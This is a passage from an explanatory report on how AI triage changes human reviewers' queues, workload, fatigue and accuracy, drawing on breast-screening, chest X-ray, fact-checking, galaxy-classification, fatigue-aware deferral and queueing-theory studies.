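
Other problems make it unclear whether 67 seconds is too high or too low for the remaining scans. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. PRAIM has times only for the AI group, so it probably lacks times for many of the scans that these radiologists found hardest, which would make the average too low. But this limitation of the viewer may have slowed down the radiologists who kept using it.

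The averages are also well above the medians, which were 16 seconds for scans with the tag and 30 for scans on which the software gave no opinion. A minority of very long readings must be pulling the averages up, and some of these may have been interrupted. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026), a Norwegian study, left out the 0.6 per cent of readings that lasted more than ten minutes, and the average fell from 48 seconds to 41.

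An office would therefore do better to time its own easy and hard cases before it starts using the software than to rely on the German figures.

### What remains in the queue

If the scans tagged as normal were removed, PRAIM's queue would still include easier cases. By the study's counts, the share of women with cancer would rise from about 6 to 14 in 1,000, and the share whom radiologists recalled would rise from about 4 to 8 per cent. More than nine in ten of the remaining women would still not be recalled for further tests, which helps to explain why the remaining scans took less than twice as long to read as the normal ones.

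A scan that software flags as suspicious may still be easy for a person to judge. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Aberdeen re-examined 1,345 scans that routine reading had cleared but the software had flagged for recall. They settled 63 per cent within 30 seconds and 90 per cent within a minute, often just by checking that nothing had changed since an earlier scan. They recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. An office that assumed its remaining cases were slow because software had flagged them could set its target too low.

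It is still uncertain how well radiologists would read if their queue were always like this. De Vries and colleagues, who also simulated several ways of using AI to reduce workload, point out that such simulations assume a change in workload does not affect how well people read. PRAIM's calculation makes the same assumption, because it treats decisions that radiologists made with normal scans in the queue as if those scans had been absent.

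The time left for the remaining scans affects how many scans software can safely remove. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied an AI risk score to 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre. Removing the 36 per cent with the lowest scores would have missed 30 cancers that radiologists had found at the time. But radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the other scans. If a shorter queue helped them find 30 per cent of those, the 39 extra cancers found would outnumber the 30 missed.

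The share of scans that software could remove without increasing the total number of missed cancers depends heavily on this assumption. In the same data, that share is about 21 per cent if radiologists find a tenth of the cancers they would otherwise have missed, and 53 per cent if they find seven-tenths. If they find no more than before, each cancer they would have caught in the removed scans adds to the total missed.

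Bernstein and colleagues give reasons to expect some improvement. Radiologists would read fewer scans, and earlier experiments found that people flag more images as abnormal when abnormal images are more common, though this can also produce more false alarms. Keeping the old hourly target might undo the improvement, because radiologists would have less time for the scans in which they were supposed to find the extra cancers.

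### Under a tenth of radiologists' working time

Screening is also a smaller part of radiologists' work than the number of scans suggests. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, where two radiologists read each of about 247,000 screening scans in 2024. At a minute per reading, which is longer than the measured average, the readings took 6.5 years of full-time work, or 9 per cent of the radiologists' total working time, ranging from 5 to 21 per cent across centres.

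The Norwegian team studied a different use of AI, in which software replaces one of the two radiologists for every scan. This would halve the reading time and save 4.5 per cent of total working time. Removing the normal scans would save about 4 per cent if it cut reading time in Norway by 43 per cent, as in PRAIM. If consensus meetings and recalls also fell as much as in PRAIM's calculation, the saving would be about 6 per cent.

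These figures limit both how much time the change could save and how tiring it could be. An average full-time radiologist in Norway spends about three hours of a 35-hour week reading screening scans. After triage, she would spend less than two hours a week on the remaining scans. She would read them in between other work that is often harder than screening, including examinations of women with symptoms. The change would be much bigger for a radiologist who reads screening scans all day.

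Replacing one reader with software in Norway would save radiologists no time if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2 per cent to about 4.8, because each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings. At 5.5 per cent, the highest rate Hovda and colleagues considered, radiologists would have more work than before.

### More disagreements to settle

When two readers disagree about a scan, other radiologists settle the case. In some programmes, they also do so whenever either reader wants to recall the woman. This work, called arbitration in Britain, is much closer to a queue with no easy cases, and that queue can become shorter or much longer depending on how a programme uses AI.

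Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies with about a million scans. Most of the programmes that used AI for triage cut first readings by 44 to 70 per cent. Arbitration stayed about the same or fell by up to 29 per cent where researchers reported it. When AI replaced one of the two readers, first readings halved, but the change in arbitration ranged from a fall of 21 per cent to a rise of 305 per cent. Most of these figures come from simulations with old scans, in which nobody had to settle a new disagreement between a person and the software.

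Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, asked 22 readers to do that, using scans from two centres in London. Arbitrations rose by 142 per cent, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22 per cent at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall.

The team reports that reading time would still fall by 36 per cent at one centre and 44 per cent at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five single readings. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, bases the same assumption on averages of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single reading. But the published percentages compare the time saved with the time for ordinary readings alone, leaving out the time arbitration took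 before the software was introduced. With that time included, the saving is about a third at both centres. It would be smaller still after counting the 8.7 per cent of women whose scans the software could not handle.

About 93 per cent of the cases in arbitration showed no cancer, so the readers had to find a few cancers among many false alarms. They rejected 93 cases that the software had correctly flagged for recall. Most of these women were diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next one. Tiredness may have contributed, but many of the cases were probably ambiguous. In 36 of the 84 cases that the team could check, the software had marked the wrong place, so looking longer at its marks would not have helped.

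PRAIM's calculation suggests that removing the normal scans would reduce the number of consensus conferences by about 19 per cent. But by the study's counts, about 20 per cent of the remaining scans would go to a conference, compared with 12 per cent of all scans.

### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

Since September 2026, screening programmes in the European Union have been able to use AI to clear plainly normal mammograms without a radiologist, a step that PRAIM only simulated. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Vara may now sell software that does this in the EU. At least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining scans, according to *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (Pixel Magazine, 2026).

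The company Oxipit had earlier received similar approval for normal chest X-rays. British law still forbids this, because a human has to sign every report. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) expect that changing the law would shorten delays, but they worry that it would leave radiologists with too many subtle or complex X-rays, which would tire them and lead to errors. They also worry that people who rarely see a normal X-ray could forget what one looks like and start to call too many images abnormal.

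Some of the remaining X-rays would still be normal, however. Nash and colleagues cite software that catches more than 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays but recognises only 28 to 67 per cent of normal ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 X-rays are normal. If the software recognises 28 per cent of those, it removes about 17 and leaves radiologists with 83 X-rays, 43 of them normal. If it recognises 67 per cent, it removes about 40 and leaves 60, 20 of them normal. As software improves, radiologists will see fewer normal X-rays, so the worry may become more serious.

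Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, agree that normal scans help readers to recalibrate, and suspect that a day of only highly complex scans would be stressful. They add that many American radiologists earn more when they read more, under a payment system that takes too little account of each case's complexity. With a flat fee per scan and PRAIM's reading times, a radiologist whose pace fell from 70 to 54 scans an hour would earn 24 per cent less for the same hours. She might speed up to protect her income even if nobody held her to the old target.

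Removing normal scans may also reduce errors. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that radiologists who see mostly normal X-rays may stop looking too soon and miss something. Parikh and Lexa describe two surveys from China on how AI affects radiologists' wellbeing. One linked AI use to more burnout and the other linked longer use to less, but neither tested the effect of using software to remove normal scans.

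### Mixing normal scans back in

Nash and colleagues suggest that hospitals could give radiologists more frequent breaks, keep a mix of cases on their lists, or send them a random selection of the X-rays that software had judged normal. They cite no tests of these remedies. Bernstein and colleagues call radiologists' performance on the remaining scans a "critical unknown". They propose measuring it by having radiologists read scans without AI and then again after software has removed different shares of them. Researchers could add a version with some normal scans put back, as long as radiologists had the same time for each difficult scan in every version.

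Returning some normal scans to the queue should reduce false alarms if radiologists lose their sense of what is normal without them. But if radiologists find more cancers because abnormal scans have become more common, returning normal scans could undo part of that benefit.

Returning some normal scans to the list uses up part of the reading time that the software saved. Of every 1,000 scans in PRAIM, about 433 would remain after triage. A programme would have to return about 144 for normal scans to make up a quarter of the list, and the saving in reading time would fall from 43 to 32 per cent. The average scan on this list would take 60 seconds, so the right pace would be 60 an hour. Breaks would also reduce the number of scans read. A radiologist who read only the remaining scans and rested for ten minutes in every hour would read about 45 an hour.

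Radiologists could also use the returned scans to check the software, as Nash and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays. In breast screening, this check would find very little. Radiologists in PRAIM found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans tagged "normal", or one in about 5,800. At 39 seconds per scan, a radiologist would need about 63 hours to find one cancer that the software had missed.

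## Fact-checkers who get only the uncertain statements, and models of reviewers who tire

The breast-screening studies mostly calculated how radiologists would do on a list without the normal scans. A fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, last revised August 2026) gave people a similarly filtered list. Software decided the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest.

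### True or false, with a search link

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each statement came from a database of claims based on Wikipedia. It appeared with a link to a Google search and, in most versions, the software's estimate of the probability that it was true. People used a slider to give their own probability, and anything above 50 per cent counted as "true". They then saw the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct decision, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

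The software was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, used without web access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements it rated at 70 per cent were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each and always saw the software's estimate, so the researchers could measure people's accuracy at every level of the software's confidence. People were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the software 73.3 per cent, but they did well on different statements. When the estimate was 50 per cent, the software was no better than chance, while people were right 62 per cent of the time. When the estimate was below 33 or above 69 per cent, people did worse than the software because they overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people overrating what they had found out for themselves, and much less to distrust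 of the software.

In the second stage, 2,000 new people each checked 40 statements, eight under each of five policies, in random order. The table compares the policies with using the software alone.

| Who decides | What people are told | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | – | 73.3% |
| People | 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% |
| People | The software's estimate | 72.3% |
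| People | One of three rough estimates (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| Software if confident, people otherwise | 57% of the remaining statements are true | 74.7% |
| Software if confident, people otherwise | The software's estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between software and people worked best, although it beat the software alone by only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the estimates for the statements they received added almost nothing, because an estimate near 50 per cent contains little information.

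### Time and effort on the uncertain statements

Under the best policy, people received about 45 per cent of the statements. The average time per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, fell from 44.6 seconds to 20.0. That is about 44 seconds for each statement that reached a person, almost the same as in the mixed queue. By the same calculation, people consulted outside sources for about 60 per cent of these statements, compared with 63 per cent in the mixed queue.

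The software therefore removed about 55 per cent of both the statements and the work. An office with this workload could leave its hourly target almost unchanged under the formula for resetting a target, whereas the German radiologists needed a cut of 24 per cent.

One reason is that the statements that were easy for the software were not always easy for people. Without its estimates, people judged 64 per cent of the uncertain statements correctly, compared with 61 per cent of those it rated as probably false and 74 per cent of those it rated as probably true.

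People may also have hurried a little when they saw only uncertain statements. In the mixed queue, they took about 40 per cent less time when the software was certain a statement was true than when it put the chance at 50 per cent. Uncertain statements should therefore have taken longer than the mixed queue's average, but when shown alone they took about that average. The published figures are too rough to show how large any speed-up was.

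### Does the rest of the queue matter?

The researchers' method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is told. The rest of the queue can affect her accuracy only because removing the confident statements changes the share that are true, and she is told the new share. Otherwise, eight puzzling statements in a row should be no harder than the same eight scattered among easier ones.

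The experiment tests this partly through an overlap between two policies, which Agarwal and colleagues call a coincidence. One policy gave people only uncertain statements and told them that 57 per cent were true. The other, which used three rough estimates, put almost exactly the same statements in its middle group and also labelled them 57 per cent, but mixed them with the others. Under both policies, accuracy was close to the 64 per cent the researchers had predicted. It was also 64 per cent when people saw the whole mixture without any estimates.

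Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people decide hard cases less well when the easy ones have been removed, and it found no sign that they do. But eight statements take only about six minutes, which is too short to tire anyone.

The whole session lasted longer, with a median of 44 minutes in the first stage. Accuracy did not clearly fall during it, but people sped up. Those who began the second stage with the full queue and the software's estimates spent 58 seconds on each statement and were right 72.1 per cent of the time. Across all positions in the session, people working under the same policy spent 45 seconds and were right 72.3 per cent of the time. They had probably learned where to look, since they got faster without becoming less accurate. The sessions were too short to show how they would do after seven hours.

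Other research suggests that the mix of right answers in a queue can matter a great deal. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The pictures came from a set that software had passed on as too difficult. The share of smooth galaxies was 50 per cent for one group, 90 per cent for a second and 10 per cent for a third.

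The researchers drew the pictures for all three groups from the same set. People correctly identified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies in the balanced queue, 62 per cent when most galaxies were smooth, and 79 per cent when few were. Accuracy did not fall over the 150 pictures, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the differences.

The averages imply that people in the mostly smooth queue called only about 57 per cent of the galaxies smooth, though 90 per cent were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that these people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. An exploratory analysis supports this, because people in the two lopsided queues were more often wrong when they switched answers after longer runs.

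The fact-checkers knew what share of their statements were true and saw the right answer each time. The galaxy classifiers had neither kind of help, which may be why the rest of the queue affected them more. The galaxy study also varied the mix of answers rather than the mix of easy and hard cases, so it does not contradict the fact-checking result.

Automatic triage can easily produce a lopsided queue. Pesenti and colleagues tested three triage methods on chest X-rays, few of which showed a collapsed lung. When the software kept 90 per cent of the X-rays, the 10 per cent it passed on included between 38 and 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung. In the imaginary rent office, software might grant the plainly valid claims and leave a queue in which 90 per cent should be refused. Reviewers who expect an even mix would grant too many. Telling them the true share should help, though it could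 also make it easier for them to refuse by default.

### What a better model leaves behind

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web access. The newer model was right on 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send only 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, whose help would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

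Even that estimate may overstate how well the human fact-checkers would do, because it assumes they would do as well on statements the new model is uncertain about as they did on those the old one was uncertain about. A person with a search engine could look up many of the facts that GPT-4o lacked. If the new model is still uncertain after searching the web, a person's search is less likely to settle the matter.

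More of the remaining statements may also be ambiguous. The researchers examined 20 cases where the new model disagreed with the database, and the database's answer was wrong or debatable in 12 of them.

### Sending cases elsewhere when a reviewer tires

Software could also take a reviewer's tiredness into account when it decides which cases to pass on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, FALCON. Most earlier methods treat a person's accuracy as fixed. FALCON counts the cases a person has already decided and is designed to maximise correct decisions over a whole session of 100 or 200 images. The user chooses roughly what share of the images should go to the person, and training applies a growing penalty if the software passes on too many or too few.

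Early in a session, FALCON might give a person an image that is difficult for the software. Late in the session, it might leave a similar image to the software, because the person's accuracy has supposedly fallen further.

The method depends on a curve that first rises and then falls. If n is the number of cases the person has decided, the two parts are

while warming up: w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (n/n₁)²

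afterwards: w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Accuracy starts at w₀, peaks at w₁ after n₁ cases, and then falls towards w₂. The fall is steepest around case n₂, and k controls how sudden it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy is 90 per cent at the start, 100 per cent after 5 cases, 96 per cent after 20, 83 per cent after 40 and 73 per cent after 60.

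Zhang and colleagues assumed this curve. They took its general shape from psychological research on practice and mental workload, and drew the numbers at random from ranges they chose. Their tests used simulated people. The two parts of the curve don't always meet. With some permitted settings, accuracy drops from 100 to 87 per cent between the tenth and eleventh cases only because of how the formulas join.

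FALCON had higher accuracy than four earlier methods on all four sets of images, averaged over every possible division of the work between software and person. On a standard set of everyday pictures, FALCON scored 74.0 per cent and the best rival 71.0. On the other three sets, it led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The table shows how its lead on the everyday pictures depended on the assumed decline in the person's performance when the researchers trained and tested the software on the same curve.

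| Assumed decline in the person's accuracy | Best earlier method | FALCON | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight: stays above 80% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 0.8 |
| Normal: peaks after about 40 steps, then falls gradually | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.8 |
| Rapid: from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps | 67.4% | 72.4% | 5.0 |

When the decline was slight, dividing the work between person and software was no longer better than giving it all to one of them.

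### How good is the fatigue curve?

The researchers tested FALCON with one performance curve from real people. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive readings, with no warming-up period. FALCON still did better than competing methods when simulated people followed this curve on images of colon tissue. But correct recalls are only part of accuracy, because a radiologist who recalls fewer women may also raise fewer false alarms.

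Most of the better evidence suggests a flatter curve. The Swedish helpline study found hardly any effect of a long shift, though it did not measure accuracy. In the fact-checking and galaxy experiments, accuracy held steady. If reviewers' accuracy barely changes, FALCON's advantage should be closer to one point than five. The curve could be steeper over a full day of hard cases, which none of these studies covered, but nobody has measured a steeper curve under those conditions.

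A routing rule based on the wrong fatigue curve could lead to more mistakes. Suppose a reviewer gets 85 per cent of difficult cases right all day, while the software gets 75 per cent right. If the curve wrongly shows her accuracy falling below 75 per cent after 60 cases, the rule will send the next 40 to the software, which will make four more mistakes than she would have. The office might never notice, because she no longer receives difficult cases late in the day. To check the curve, the office would have to keep sending her some difficult cases at random times.

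FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and leaves out recovery during breaks. Its simulated people are as accurate on a puzzling image as on an obvious one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases are probably more tiring and plan to allow for this. A fatigue curve measured on a mixed queue may not apply once automatic triage removes the easy cases. Counting cases also cannot show whether errors come from tiredness or haste, and a reviewer who is rushing might benefit more from a more realistic target than from a change in routing.

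### Why a few long cases delay everyone

Reviewers can fall behind even if they never tire. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study offices where AI writes a first draft and a person checks it. Their paper is theoretical and has no field data. If cases arrive at random and one reviewer or team takes them in turn, the average wait before work on a case begins is

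wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

where m is the average time a case takes and ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. The variability c² is the variance of case times divided by the square of their average.

Suppose a case takes an hour on average and the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, so the first factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If c² is 0.10, which means that most cases take about an hour, the wait is

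4 × 1.10/2 × 1 = 2.2 hours

If c² is 1.25, because many cases are short and a few are very long, the wait is

4 × 2.25/2 × 1 = 4.5 hours

The average case takes the same time in both offices, but people wait about twice as long in the second.

This happens because long cases fill more of the day. If nine cases take half an hour each and a tenth takes five and a half hours, the average is one hour, but the long case takes up 55 per cent of the working time. Someone who arrives while the reviewer is busy is therefore more likely than not to find her working on the long case.

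Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI drafts can create this pattern. In their main example, doing a case by hand takes an hour on average, with a c² of 0.10. Checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of cases come back later because the reviewer missed an error. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25. If a new case arrives every two hours on average, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 cases arrive per hour, because the time it saves then outweighs the added variability.

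The harm in this example is smaller than it sounds, because the wait doesn't include the time spent working on the case. With one case every two hours, the total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes either way.

Automatic triage has a different effect, because it removes short cases instead of adding long ones. If the rent reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time with the mixed queue, c² is about 1.15 and a file waits 45 minutes on average. After the software takes the easy files, she is busy only 57 per cent of the time. If every hard file takes exactly half an hour, the average wait falls to 20 minutes. But if her manager then gives her a colleague's hard files until she is busy 80 per cent of the time again, the wait rises to an hour. It is longer than with the mixed queue, even though handling times no longer vary, because each file ahead in the queue takes about three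 times as long as the old average.

### Checking less when the queue is long

A long queue also changes how carefully it makes sense to check. In the model, each minute spent on a draft delays everyone behind it. Another minute is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs that delay. The reviewer should therefore check a draft only if its risk of containing an error is above

θ/(κK)

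where θ is the cost to the rest of the queue of an hour's checking, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the harm from an error that gets through. When the queue grows, θ rises and more drafts go through unchecked.

In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common and take up more of the reviewer's time. The resulting congestion raises the threshold from 11 to 33 per cent. The best checking time for a draft with a 50 per cent risk falls from 46 minutes to 13, even though more drafts need checking.

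The Pap-test screeners in Indianapolis also did fewer full reviews when they worked faster, though they were trying to meet a personal goal rather than clear a backlog. In the model, even a fresh, conscientious reviewer might do the same. Her choice is sensible only if K includes the full harm to other people. If the office counts the cost of correcting a rent decision but not the harm to a family that loses its flat, she will check too little.

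### When AI can rescue an overloaded queue

If work arrives faster than reviewers can do it, the queue keeps growing. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI drafts can stop this only if the time to check a draft, plus the average time spent correcting missed errors, is less than the time to do the case by hand.

The office must also use AI for enough of its cases. In the main example, a case takes 60 minutes by hand and 51 with AI. If 11 cases arrive every ten hours, a single reviewer can keep up only by using AI for at least 61 per cent of them. If 12 arrive, she will fall behind even if she uses it for every case. Meeting these conditions stops the queue from growing without limit, but the wait may still be long.

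Software that decides cases outright can relieve a queue more easily, because nobody has to check a draft, but its mistakes may still lead to appeals. In the rent office, the 30 easy files used to take two hours a day. If one of those 30 automatic decisions each day led to an appeal that took the reviewer two hours, she would save no time. If another department handled the appeals, her records would still show the full two hours saved.
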